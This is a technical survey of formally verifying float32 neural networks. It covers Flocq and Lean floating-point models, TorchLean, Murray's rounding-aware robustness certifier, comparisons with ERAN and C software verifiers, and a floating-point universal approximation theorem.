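### Flocq's addition theorem

Flocq describes overflow with a separate data type that has four forms: a signed zero, a signed infinity, NaN, and a finite number. A finite number consists of a sign, a positive whole-number significand and an exponent, with a proof that the significand and exponent fit the format. For float32, the type's two parameters are the precision, 24, and the exponent limit, 128. Addition on this type is a program that works on integers, so Rocq's kernel can run it.

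A function named `B2R` converts a value of this type to a real number. It maps a finite number to its value, and it maps zeros, infinities and NaN to 0. The theorem `Bplus_correct` uses `B2R` to relate the two models. Let x and y be finite float32 numbers, let ⊕ be the bit-level addition in some rounding mode, and let

r = round(B2R(x) + B2R(y))

with round in the same mode. If |r| < 2¹²⁸, then all of the following hold:

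- B2R(x ⊕ y) = r.
- x ⊕ y is finite.
- The sign of x ⊕ y is the sign of the exact sum B2R(x) + B2R(y), if that sum is not zero. If it is zero, x ⊕ y is −0 when x and y both have a minus sign and +0 otherwise. The one exception is the mode that always rounds down, in which x ⊕ y is −0 when at least one of them has a minus sign and +0 otherwise.

If |r| ≥ 2¹²⁸, then x and y have the same sign, and x ⊕ y is the overflow result for that sign and rounding mode. In the default mode this is an infinity.

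The theorem tests the rounded sum r because an exact sum can slightly exceed the largest float32 number, 2¹²⁸ − 2¹⁰⁴, and still round back to it. It requires x and y to be finite because `B2R` maps infinities to 0. Without that condition, the theorem would imply that infinity plus 1 has the value 1.

Multiplication, division and square root have similar theorems. A proof about a whole neuron applies them one operation at a time, so the user must show that every intermediate result stays below 2¹²⁸. For example, if x and y are both 2¹²⁷, their exact sum is 2¹²⁸ and x ⊕ y is +∞. Subtracting 2¹²⁷ then still gives +∞, whereas the rounded-real model gives 2¹²⁷.

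Rocq's kernel can also compute with the processor's float64 instructions, which is much faster but requires the reader to trust the processor's arithmetic as well.

### TorchLean's layers

TorchLean separates four meanings of a float32 calculation. The table shows how each of them reads a single addition.

| Layer | Meaning of a + b | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Real specification | the exact sum | Lean definition |
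| `FP32` | the exact sum, rounded to a float32 number | Lean definition |
| `IEEE32Exec` | an operation on two 32-bit patterns | Lean definition that can run |
| Native execution | whatever Lean's runtime, a graphics card or an outside library returns | declared assumption |

`FP32` is a rounded-real model in Flocq's style. TorchLean's *FP32* gives it 24 binary digits of precision and an exponent function with gradual underflow, so it includes subnormal numbers. It leaves out infinities and NaN. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* justifies this by arguing that if every robustness theorem had to handle all the special cases of IEEE 754, most theorems would be harder to read than the properties they are about.

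The guide names theorems that connect `IEEE32Exec` to `FP32` for addition, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add. Like `Bplus_correct`, they equate the real value of the bit-level result with the rounded real result, provided the inputs and the result are finite and operation-specific conditions are met. George and colleagues extend the link from single operations to whole expressions, again only for runs that never produce an infinity or NaN.

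Another group of theorems covers the other inputs too. They use a conversion that returns a number for a finite result and `none` for an infinity or NaN, so an overflow cannot be mistaken for an ordinary 0. The theorem for addition states which of the two outcomes occurs.

Besides its assumption about Lean's runtime arithmetic, TorchLean makes one about single operations on a graphics card, called `NativePrimitiveAgreement`. Under this assumption, theorems in TorchLean bound the error of a native addition whose result is finite. TorchLean's theorems do not cover rounding modes other than the default, or the flags that a processor raises after an overflow or an invalid operation.

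According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's arithmetic and rounding proofs now come from FloatLib, a separate Lean library that covers float32, 128-bit floats, custom binary formats, decimal formats and posits (an alternative to the IEEE formats). Users can run code on the processor with either FloatLib's float32 arithmetic or Lean's native `Float32`. The proofs still do not cover code that runs on the graphics card.

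### Lean's built-in floats

Lean's two built-in floating-point types, the 64-bit `Float` and `Float32`, were opaque to the kernel until version 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026. That version gave each type a logical model, according to its release notes (Lean 2026). George and colleagues, who cite the manual as of 24 May 2026, and TorchLean's guide describe the types as they were before this change.

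Lean's *Init.Data.Float.Model.Float32* models a float32 as a 32-bit unsigned integer, except that only one bit pattern may represent NaN. IEEE 754 has 16,777,214 float32 patterns for NaN, and processors differ in which one they return, so Lean replaces them all with a single pattern.

To add two numbers, the model unpacks each 32-bit integer into one of four forms (a signed infinity, NaN, a signed zero or a finite number), much as in Flocq. It then computes and rounds the sum and packs the result into 32 bits. A number too large for the format becomes an infinity during packing.

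Compiled Lean programs use the processor's floating-point instructions instead of the model and run as fast as before. Lean's developers compared the model with native arithmetic on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a test suite for IEEE 754 arithmetic.

Lean's developers also rewrote the conversion of decimals such as 0.1 to `Float`. The new version rounds correctly, passes more than five million tests, and runs in the kernel. Lean can now prove by calculation that 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3, an example given in the release notes. The inequality holds in float64 but not in float32, where the sum rounds to the number that represents 0.3.

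A user stating a theorem about floats in Lean has to choose between two kinds of equality. Logical equality, written `=`, compares bit patterns, so NaN equals itself and 0.0 differs from −0.0. The IEEE comparison, written `==`, gives the opposite answer in both cases. Multiplying a weight of −1 by an input of 0 gives −0, so a theorem stating that a neuron's output `=` 0 can be false even when the output `==` 0.

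The documentation for `Float32` from Lean shows which operations have a definition.

| The kernel can calculate | The kernel cannot calculate |
|---|---|
| addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | exponential, logarithm, powers |
| square root, negation, absolute value | sine, cosine, tanh and related functions |
| comparisons | cube root, floor, ceiling, rounding to a whole number |
| tests for NaN, infinity and finiteness | scaling by a power of two |
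| conversion to and from bits and integers | conversion between `Float32` and `Float`, conversion to text |

In that documentation, comparisons are still described as operations the kernel cannot calculate. Those comments appear to predate the change, since the release notes list comparison among the operations that now use the model, and the proof about 0.1 + 0.2 depends on one. The entry for integers is also newer than some of the comments. According to the release notes in Lean (2026), version 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, connects the types to an existing model of conversions to and from signed integers. It also adds named constants for infinity and NaN.

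The modelled operations do not cover some common ways of running a network. The conversion between float32 and float64 is opaque, so the kernel cannot evaluate a program that multiplies in float32 and adds in float64. The fused multiply-add is not modelled either, so a user who needs it has to define it, as TorchLean did.

### The neuron in a bit-level model

The three-weight neuron uses only multiplication and addition, so Lean's kernel can evaluate it. Entering the weights by their bits avoids the decimal conversions that caused confusion in the Isabelle project. The float32 bit patterns, in hexadecimal, are 4B800000 for 2²⁴, 3F800000 for 1, CB800000 for −2²⁴ and BF000000 for the bias −1/2.

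At the input (1, 1, 1) the products are exact, and the first addition is

8,388,608 × 2¹ + 8,388,608 × 2⁻²³ = 140,737,496,743,936 × 2⁻²³

The significand on the right has 48 bits, and float32 keeps 24. The 24 dropped bits are a 1 followed by 23 zeros, which is exactly half a unit in the last place, so the tie rule applies. The rounded result is 8,388,608 × 2¹, or 16,777,216. Adding −16,777,216 gives +0, and adding the bias gives −1/2.

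In Lean, a user can state a theorem that the float32 network's output is −1/2 and prove it with `rfl`, a tactic that succeeds when the kernel evaluates both sides to the same result. The same file can also contain a proof that the exact model's output is 1/2, because the two theorems are about different functions.

The user's definition also fixes the order of the sum. Lean has two standard functions for combining a numbered list of terms. `Fin.foldl` starts with the first term, and `Fin.foldr` starts with the last. On this neuron, `Fin.foldl` gives −1/2. `Fin.foldr` starts by adding −16,777,216 and −1/2, which rounds away the bias, and ends at 1, so the decision changes from "no" to "yes".

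Before version 4.33.0, Lean's kernel could evaluate `Fin.foldr` but not `Fin.foldl`. Replacing `Fin.foldl` with `Fin.foldr` doesn't change a sum of real numbers, but rounding makes the order of additions matter in float32, so the resulting proof would have been correct but about a different function.

The rounded-real and bit-level models agree at (1, 1, 1). They give different results when the first and third inputs are 2¹⁰⁴.

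| Input | Exact model | Rounded-real model | Bit-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| (2¹⁰⁴, 1, 2¹⁰⁴) | 1/2 | −1/2 | NaN |

In the second row, the first product is 2¹²⁸, which overflows to +∞ in the bit-level model. The third product overflows to −∞, and adding the two gives NaN. The rounded-real model has no upper limit, so it computes 2¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸ = 0 and then adds the bias. The theorems that connect the models do not apply here because these two products overflow.

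Such cases are usually easy to rule out for a network with bounded inputs. If this neuron's inputs lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values of its terms sum to at most about 33.6 million, while the largest finite float32 value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The rounding errors in the partial sums are far too small to push them past that limit.

Evaluating a network on a single input can refute a claim about a range, such as the claim that the alarm neuron's output is positive for every x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5. Proving a true claim about the same range by evaluation alone would take 12,582,913 runs, one for each float32 number in it. With hundreds of pixels varying independently, there are too many inputs to evaluate one by one, so a proof needs an argument that covers many inputs at once.

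### Other Lean libraries

Lean's manual advises against building a large theory directly on the built-in model. It recommends that a library define its own floating-point numbers, prove that its operations give the same results as the built-in ones, and then transfer its theorems to `Float` and `Float32`. Several libraries could do this.

FloatSpec is a translation of Flocq into Lean 4, with executable reference operations. Its proofs were still incomplete in January 2026. Two separate projects are called Flean. The one by the GitHub user MinusGix covers all five IEEE rounding modes and their error bounds, and its definitions are meant to work with any suitable number system, including the reals and the rationals. The other planned to reason about Lean's `Float` by stating its behavior as axioms. For the operations in the left column of the table above, Lean users can now prove these facts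 from Lean's definitions instead, which removes the risk of a careless axiom that Certigrad's developers warned about.

FloatLib is the library most closely connected to neural networks, since TorchLean depends on it. TorchLean's current overview mentions no theorem that FloatLib's float32 addition equals Lean's. Such a theorem would let results proved with FloatLib apply to ordinary Lean programs that use `Float32`.

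The new definitions also change what TorchLean has to assume. Its assumption `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec` could not be proved when the project introduced it, because the operations it covers were opaque. For the basic operations, part of it is now a mathematical question about whether two Lean definitions agree. The definitions may still differ on NaN, since `IEEE32Exec` stores raw bit patterns and Lean allows only one NaN. Whether the compiled program matches Lean's definition still has to be tested.

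### Formats with very few bits

Networks increasingly run in formats much smaller than float32. An IEEE working group, P3109, is preparing a standard for such formats, and Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) have built FLoPS, a formal model of the draft in Lean. The draft defines a family of formats with four parameters: the number of bits, the precision, whether negative numbers are allowed, and the domain, which governs the special values. Some of these formats have only one bit of precision.

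Rounding to nearest in Flocq needs care when a format has only one significant bit. The only positive numbers the format can represent are powers of two, so 3 is a tie between 2 and 4. The usual rule breaks ties by picking the candidate with the even significand, but 2 is 1 × 2¹ and 4 is 1 × 2², so both significands are 1 and the format needs a different rule.

The draft also allows saturation, which replaces a result that is too large with the largest finite number, m. With saturation, (m + m) − m evaluates to m − m = 0. With infinities, it would evaluate to +∞, which a program can detect. Because saturated results are finite, proving that every value stays finite does not rule out overflow, although it does for float32.

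The draft also includes stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, usually with a higher chance of choosing the nearer number. Adding the same two numbers can then give different results, so a formal definition has to take the random choice as an extra input or describe a set or distribution of results.

FLoPS may need updating as the standard changes. Chang and colleagues published it in February 2026, and IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026), which is still a draft, reached version 4.0 on 26 June.

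### The cost of bit-level evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a timing for a kernel that evaluates a whole float32 network bit by bit. The nearest measurement is for a Lean program that uses `IEEE32Exec` outside the kernel. George and colleagues ran one step of a search for inputs on which a small neural controller might fail, starting from the same weights in Python and in TorchLean. Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. Nine of the ten candidate inputs had a positive loss in Python, compared with seven in TorchLean.

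A kernel would very likely be slower than this program because it has to check each step of the calculation as part of a proof. Tobler and colleagues' experiments include an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, which needs about 216,000 multiplications and as many additions per image. Assuming one millisecond per operation, the kernel would take about seven minutes per image.

TorchLean's much faster results come from native floating point. On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, its strongest method verified 6 in about 14 seconds. An external program that searched for better bounds verified 13 in about 8 seconds. The Lean program that checks such bounds uses Lean's runtime `Float`, so these results rely on the assumption that this arithmetic behaves as intended.

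George and colleagues call the checked results "Lean-verified". TorchLean's current overview uses a stricter standard, under which a successful run of a checking program is only a report that the checker accepted the data. A proof also needs a theorem that the checker is sound and kernel-checked evidence that it accepted the data. Native evaluation can supply a theorem quickly, but the theorem then depends on an extra axiom.

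### What remains assumed

A formal model defines the result of each operation. To apply a theorem about the model to a deployed network, a user has to assume that the network performs the same operations in the same order. The tests of Lean's model do not cover PyTorch or graphics cards.

Testing every float32 addition is impractical, because two inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations and checking a billion per second would take about 585 years. A function of one input, such as the square root, has only 4.3 billion cases, so a computer can check them all. According to Lean's manual, the match between the model and the runtime also depends on outside code leaving the processor's floating-point settings alone. A library that changes the rounding mode, or sets the processor to replace subnormal results with zero, could make compiled Lean programs produce results that differ from the model's.

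The kernel may have bugs, which matters most when the proof comes from someone else. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three flaws that made it possible to prove a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, one of Certigrad's authors, found them with the company's internal AI models. All three required a deliberately constructed input, so ordinary use would not have triggered them. The independent checker nanoda caught the known attacks based on one of the flaws but accepted the false proof based on another, so a second checker reduces the risk without removing it.

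Bit-level evaluation also relies on the kernel's large-integer arithmetic, for which Lean normally uses GMP, an external library. By default, Lean 4.34.0 does not build with GMP versions older than 6.3.0, because their bugs could in rare cases lead Lean to accept false results.

Elementary functions are the largest gap for networks that use tanh or softmax. `FP32` defines the exponential as the exact real exponential, rounded once. A theorem about `FP32` therefore covers the deployed function only if the library rounds correctly, which IEEE 754 does not require, or if the user assumes a bound on the library's error.

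Lean's built-in model does not define the exponential or the sine, and the manual shows that the kernel cannot even prove that sin 0 is 0. Native evaluation can prove it, but again requires an axiom. A user can avoid both problems by writing the exponential as a short program of additions and multiplications, which the kernel can run, provided the deployed network uses exactly that program.

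## Proofs that cover the float32 execution

Researchers can prove a property of a float32 network for a whole region of inputs in two ways. They can prove that the exact model satisfies the property with some margin, and then prove that the float32 network deviates from that model by less than the margin. Or they can reason directly about the float32 program, without the exact model.

Murray's certifier uses the exact model to cover the float32 execution. It keeps the Lipschitz test from Tobler and colleagues' program and also subtracts a bound on how far the float32 execution deviates from the exact model. The derivation of that bound starts from the rounding of a single multiplication.

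### The rounding error of a long sum

For a product that does not overflow, one formula can hold both the relative error and the absolute error of subnormal results:

computed(a × b) = ab(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻²⁴ and |η| ≤ 2⁻¹⁵⁰

For sums, η is 0.

Suppose that a neuron adds three products from left to right. If none of them is subnormal, the computer returns

((w₁z₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂z₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₃) + w₃z₃(1 + δ₄))(1 + δ₅)

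Three of these factors apply to w₁z₁, and two apply to w₃z₃. In general, a product picks up one factor when the processor computes it and one more for each addition it goes through. A sum of n products has n − 1 additions, so no product picks up more than n factors. Each factor lies between 1 − u and 1 + u, so rounding changes a product by at most the fraction

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

The error of the whole sum is therefore at most

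γₙ × (|w₁z₁| + |w₂z₂| + … + |wₙzₙ|)

plus an underflow term of at most (1 + γₙ) × n × 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

When n × u is small, γₙ is close to n × u. For a neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, γ₇₈₄ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in float32. The table compares this value with those for other formats and input sizes.

| Format | 128 inputs | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
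| float32 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| float16 | 0.064 | 0.47 | 3.5 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a float16 neuron that takes all of them as inputs, the error bound is 3.5 times the sum of the absolute values of the weight-input products, which is too large to be useful.

The γₙ bound holds in whatever order the n products are added, because each product goes through at most n − 1 additions. It therefore holds for every processor and thread count, provided that the software adds these n products. It does not cover the Winograd method, which computes different products.

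The actual error can come close to the worst-case bound. Suppose a neuron starts with 16,777,216 and adds 1 a thousand times in float32. Each sum rounds back down to 16,777,216, so the final error is 1,000. The bound for these 1,001 terms is about 1,001.

For the three-weight neuron at (1, 1, 1), the bias counts as a fourth term, so the bound is γ₄ × 33,554,433.5, or about 8. The true deviation lies between −1 and 1/2, depending on how the machine groups the terms.

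Murray proved his results in Rocq using LAProof, a library of accuracy proofs for linear algebra by Kellison, Appel, Tekriwal and Bindel. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), LAProof's error bounds for dot products, matrix-vector products and matrix products all account for underflow. LAProof defines a dot product as a sum taken in one sequential order, so Rocq's kernel has checked Murray's theorems only for that order. For other orders, the reader relies on the counting argument above.

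### Carrying the error through the layers

Every layer after the first receives inputs that already contain small rounding errors. To track these errors, Murray computes two bounds for each layer k that hold for every input within distance ε of the image x. The norm of the exact activation vector is at most rₖ, and the norm of the float32 activations' deviation from it is at most Dₖ.

r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε

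rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ rₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖

Here ‖Wₖ‖ is the operator norm of the weight matrix. The deviation starts at D₀ = 0, because the input is already in float32, and then follows the recurrence

Dₖ = (‖Wₖ‖ + γ‖|Wₖ|‖) Dₖ₋₁ + γ‖|Wₖ|‖ rₖ₋₁ + u‖bₖ‖

For a layer with n inputs, γ stands for γₙ₊₁, because adding the bias requires one more rounding. The matrix |Wₖ| contains the absolute values of the entries of Wₖ. The formula omits the underflow term, which stays below 10⁻⁴⁰ for float32 networks of the size discussed here.

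The part with Dₖ₋₁ is the old deviation, stretched by the layer. The rest is new rounding error, which depends on |Wₖ| because rounding errors grow with the size of each product, whatever its sign. |Wₖ| can stretch vectors more than Wₖ does. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches vectors by a factor of at most √2, but without the minus sign it stretches them by up to 2. ReLU adds nothing to the recurrence because it does not round and never increases the distance between two vectors.

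The deviation depends strongly on the norms ‖Wₖ‖. For example, a network might have eight layers with 128 inputs each, no biases, ‖|Wₖ|‖ = 5 and r₀ = 10. If ‖Wₖ‖ = 1, each layer adds about 0.0004 to the deviation, for a total of about 0.003. If ‖Wₖ‖ = 2, the activations and the deviation from earlier layers can both double at every layer, and the total is about 0.39.

The formula for one operation fails after an overflow, so the certifier has to rule that out for every input within distance ε. At each layer, it multiplies the length of the longest row of weights by rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁. This product, S, is a limit on the sum of the absolute products in any row. The certifier then checks that

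S(1 + γₙ) + (underflow term) + (largest bias) < 3.4 × 10³⁸

and that no single product can exceed the same limit. The check at layer k uses Dₖ₋₁, and Dₖ is valid only once that check has passed. Since D₀ is 0, the certifier can work forward from the input without circular reasoning. At the input (2¹⁰⁴, 1, 2¹⁰⁴), where the three-weight neuron returns NaN, the check fails and the certifier refuses to certify.

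All of this requires upper bounds on the norms of Wₖ and |Wₖ|. Textbook formulas overestimate the norm of each hidden layer in Murray's networks by a factor of 4 to 16. The certificate multiplies the norms together, so the final figure would be at least 10,000 times too large. Murray uses Gram iteration, as Tobler and colleagues did, but multiplies the matrices in float64 instead of exact fractions. He bounds the error of each matrix product with γₙ, this time using float64's u, and adds this bound to the estimate so that it never falls below the true norm. For the CIFAR-10 network this takes 19.5 seconds instead of tens of hours, and the results agree with the exact-fraction ones to about ten digits.

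### From the exact lead to the float32 lead

Let m(x) be the winning class's lead over some rival in the exact model, and m̂(x) its lead in float32. The last layer computes the two classes' scores as separate sums whose rounding errors may not cancel, so a bound on |m̂ − m| has to add them. Let E₀ be this bound at the image x and E₁ the bound for all inputs within distance ε of x.

Let x′ be any such input, and let L be the exact model's Lipschitz bound. Three steps lead from the float32 lead at x′ back to the one at x:

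- m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁
- m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L × ε
- m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₀

The Lipschitz step works only in exact arithmetic, because float32 outputs can jump. Murray therefore has to cross from float32 to the exact model at x′ and back again at x, and he pays for rounding both times. Together, the three steps show that m̂(x′) is positive whenever

m̂(x) > L × ε + E₀ + E₁

If this holds for every other class, the float32 network gives every input within distance ε the same class as x. Comparing two scores involves no rounding, so choosing the class from the scores adds no error.

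At (1, 1, 1), the three-weight neuron's float32 lead for "no" is 1/2 and L × ε is about 0.47, so exact-arithmetic certification wrongly accepted the answer. The certifier's formula uses the lengths of the weight and input vectors instead of the individual products. It gives about 9.8 for each of E₀ and E₁, so the test fails by a wide margin. The test also fails at (1, 0, 1), where "no" is correct in both float32 and exact arithmetic.

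### Activation functions

The theorem requires an activation function that the computer evaluates without rounding. ReLU qualifies, as do the absolute value and hard tanh, which clips numbers to the range from −1 to 1. Sigmoid and tanh do not, because their implementations round and the recurrence has no term for that error. Sigmoid also violates the assumption that the function maps 0 to 0.

Murray expects each such function to add one term to a bound he has already proved. He says the same of batch normalization, which rescales activations, and of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. He cites analyses by Beuzeville and colleagues and by El Arar and colleagues that handle rounding in the activation function. Both analyses cover a single input and assume nothing overflows, so neither is a robustness certificate on its own.

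### How much the float32 guarantee costs

Murray tested the certifier on six networks of dense layers. Three came from Tobler and colleagues' work, and he trained the other three to classify handwritten characters (EMNIST, with 62 or 47 classes) and particle collisions (HIGGS). His main measure is verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies as robust.

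| Test set | Distance | Exact model | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

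The loss from the float32 guarantee is less than four percentage points on every network except the one for CIFAR-10, where it is 19. The CIFAR-10 loss is larger because the inputs are longer relative to the certified distance. Network size doesn't explain it, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers. New rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while L × ε grows with the certified distance. A CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as that distance, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance E₀ + E₁ was 1.09 times L × ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST.

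The certifier also loses more inputs to rounding when layers are wider, because γₙ grows with n. On HIGGS, the share of inputs lost rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons.

The last column of the table replaces some worst-case bounds with measurements. The certifier runs the same network on x in float64, where the worst-case deviation is tiny. The float32 deviation at x is at most the distance between the float32 and float64 activations plus that tiny bound. This replaces most of E₀. The float64 run also gives the size of the activations at x, which is usually far below rₖ. Adding the most they can change within distance ε gives a smaller bound to use in the recurrence for E₁.

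The certificate covers other orders of addition even though the measurement comes from one run, because the measurement only helps to determine the exact model's lead at x. The bound for the other inputs still uses γₙ.

At float64, the guarantee does not reduce the number of certified inputs on any network. At float16, no inputs are certified. For CIFAR-10 at float16, the certifier does not attempt certification, because n × u is 1.5 in the first layer and Murray set it to stop when this product is 1 or above.

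In all three formats, the certifier also rejected every counterexample Murray had found against exact-arithmetic certification. On the networks with cancelling biases, it certified nothing at the usual distances. This is safe but very conservative, since Murray's search had refuted only a small share of the certificates on those networks.

All six networks came from a training method that keeps Lipschitz bounds small. Networks trained without it usually have much larger norms, and both L and the deviation bound would grow with them.

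### Comparison with ERAN

As far as Murray knows, ERAN, from ETH Zürich, is the only other public verifier that covers floating-point execution and has worked on networks of this size. Its component GPUPoly runs on a graphics card and bounds each neuron above and below by linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons, then substitutes these expressions backward until the bounds depend only on the input. According to the poster by Serre, Müller and colleagues, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, GPUPoly rounds its own calculations outward. It also moves numbers to the next representable value before adding them, to allow for rounding when the network runs.

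The size of that step depends on the precision of the analysis, so GPUPoly has to calculate in float32 to certify a float32 network. Its own rounding errors then dominate the result. For a fairer comparison, Murray built a version that calculates in float64 and widens each product by float32's rounding error. This version underestimates the rounding error of the additions, so it is not a sound float32 verifier, and its figures overstate what GPUPoly can verify. The table shows verified robust accuracy for each version.

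| Test set | Exact model | Float32, generous version | Float32, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly beats Murray's certifier in exact arithmetic but does much worse in float32. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply through the depth and width of the network. Murray's certifier subtracts a single total for rounding error from the top class's lead. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

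The comparison favors ERAN in that it measures distance differently and so had a smaller region to certify, but it also favors Murray because the networks were trained in a way that suited Lipschitz certificates.

GPUPoly's developers claim that its certificates hold for any order of addition, and Murray assumes this. The sum of 16,777,216 and a thousand ones casts doubt on the claim. If the analysis adds the ones first, moving each product by one float32 step gives a lower limit of 16,778,214. A machine that starts with the large number returns 16,777,216, which is far below that limit. The γₙ bound covers both orders because it grows with the number of terms.

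### What the Rocq proofs leave out

Rocq's kernel has checked every numbered result in Murray's paper. The proofs assume ten axioms about the operator norm. One states that the norm exists, and the others give textbook properties, such as that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Six more axioms, for real numbers and classical logic, come from Rocq's standard library. The norm axioms are low-risk, though defining the norm and proving its properties would remove the need for them.

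The larger gap is that no theorem covers the certifier, a Python program of about 2,000 lines, so its certificate for a particular image is not a theorem that the kernel has checked. Murray tested the exact-arithmetic part against Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier and got identical outputs on their three networks. He audited the floating-point part by hand and leaves generating the program from the Rocq proofs to future work.

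Generative AI helped write the proofs and the program. The kernel checks the proofs, but readers depend on Murray's own review for the definitions, theorem statements and Python code.

The theorems also assume IEEE 754 arithmetic with subnormals. When Murray tested TensorFlow on a processor, he found that its float32 calculations replace subnormals with zero and that it has no supported way to turn this off. He therefore ran the networks with a plain numpy program that performs one operation at a time. His extended analysis covers arithmetic that replaces subnormals with zero. It replaces 2⁻¹⁵⁰ with 2⁻¹²⁶, includes this error for additions too, and starts with a D₀ slightly above 0. The extra error is negligible in float32, but he has not checked this extension in Rocq.

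### Verifying the program directly

A software verifier for C needs no deviation bound, because it analyzes the floating-point operations in the program. The user writes a short test program around the network. For example, to check that ReLU returns 0 for inputs of at most 0, the program declares an arbitrary float, assumes that it is at most 0, calls the ReLU function and jumps to an error if the result is not 0. The verifier has to determine whether any input can reach the error.

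ESBMC, one of the eight tools that Manino and colleagues tested, verifies C programs by bounded model checking. It translates the program's steps into a logical formula about the values of the variables, then uses an automatic solver to check whether some input satisfies the formula and reaches the error being checked for. A correct answer is bit-exact for the C program as written.

The formulas quickly become too hard to solve. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. The average tool solved 42% of the problems on single layers with 2 to 10 values, 3% on control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, and none on networks that estimate probability densities. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems about small networks with a known Lipschitz bound, and ten of those 16 were about networks of the smallest size, four neurons per layer.

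Of the tools, CBMC solved the most problems, 371 of 912, but it gave 121 wrong answers, all false alarms. PeSCo wrongly declared ten unsafe programs safe, a more dangerous error than a false alarm. ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong answers. Many errors came from mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code is not available to the tools. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of the MUSL library, nearly all of CBMC's wrong answers on problems with such functions disappeared, and the number of correct answers changed little.

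Between its 2025 and 2026 versions, ESBMC went from ten wrong answers to none, but the number of problems it solved fell from 231 to 114.

Some of these problems came from the VNN-COMP competition, whose verifiers reason about real numbers. Manino and colleagues translated the networks into C and reran the known counterexamples in float32. They removed two of the 208 properties that the competition's tools had refuted, because none of the counterexamples to those two worked in float32. They had no independent way to confirm in C the properties that the tools had declared safe, so some labels in this part of the benchmark still depend on results for the exact-arithmetic model.

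Proof assistants can also reason about C code. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes how LAProof's developers connected a C program to their error bound for multiplying a sparse matrix (one with mostly zero weights) by a vector. They used VCFloat, a Rocq tool for floating-point reasoning, and the Verified Software Toolchain, which proves C programs correct in Rocq. Rocq's kernel checks the link between the bound and the source code, whereas Murray's work has no kernel-checked link. A proof for a whole network would need such a link for every layer and for the certifier.

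### Mixed-integer encodings with room for rounding

A float-sound version of MIPVerify's encoding has to allow for every result that rounding could produce. For example, it can replace the equation z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b with a constraint that z lies in an interval around w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b wide enough to contain the float32 result. If this looser problem has no solution, no float32 run can violate the property.

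FMIPVerify (Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, using intervals of real numbers. According to Murray, its published tests use networks about a tenth the size of his, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The intervals account only for the network's rounding, so the method needs a separate safeguard against the solver's own float64 errors, which Zombori and colleagues exploited.

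### A theorem that needed a new proof for floats

Theorems about what networks can express also depend on the arithmetic. The universal approximation theorem states that, over the real numbers, some network comes as close as desired to any given continuous function on a bounded region. A later version states that, for any such function, interval analysis of some network gives nearly the exact range of outputs for every box of inputs, so provable robustness does not limit what networks can express.

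Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, explain why the proof fails for floats. One building block of the proof is a small network that returns the smaller of two numbers:

½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

The network works in exact arithmetic, but in float32, with x = 1 and y = 2⁻²⁵, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so it returns 0 instead of 2⁻²⁵. Another version of the proof multiplies a neuron's output by a constant that grows as the allowed error shrinks, and that multiplication can overflow in floating point.

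Hwang and colleagues use a new construction to prove a stronger result. For any function, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose interval analysis gives the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. This is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs. The theorem covers most common activation functions, if the computer rounds them correctly, and it assumes that the network adds terms from left to right.

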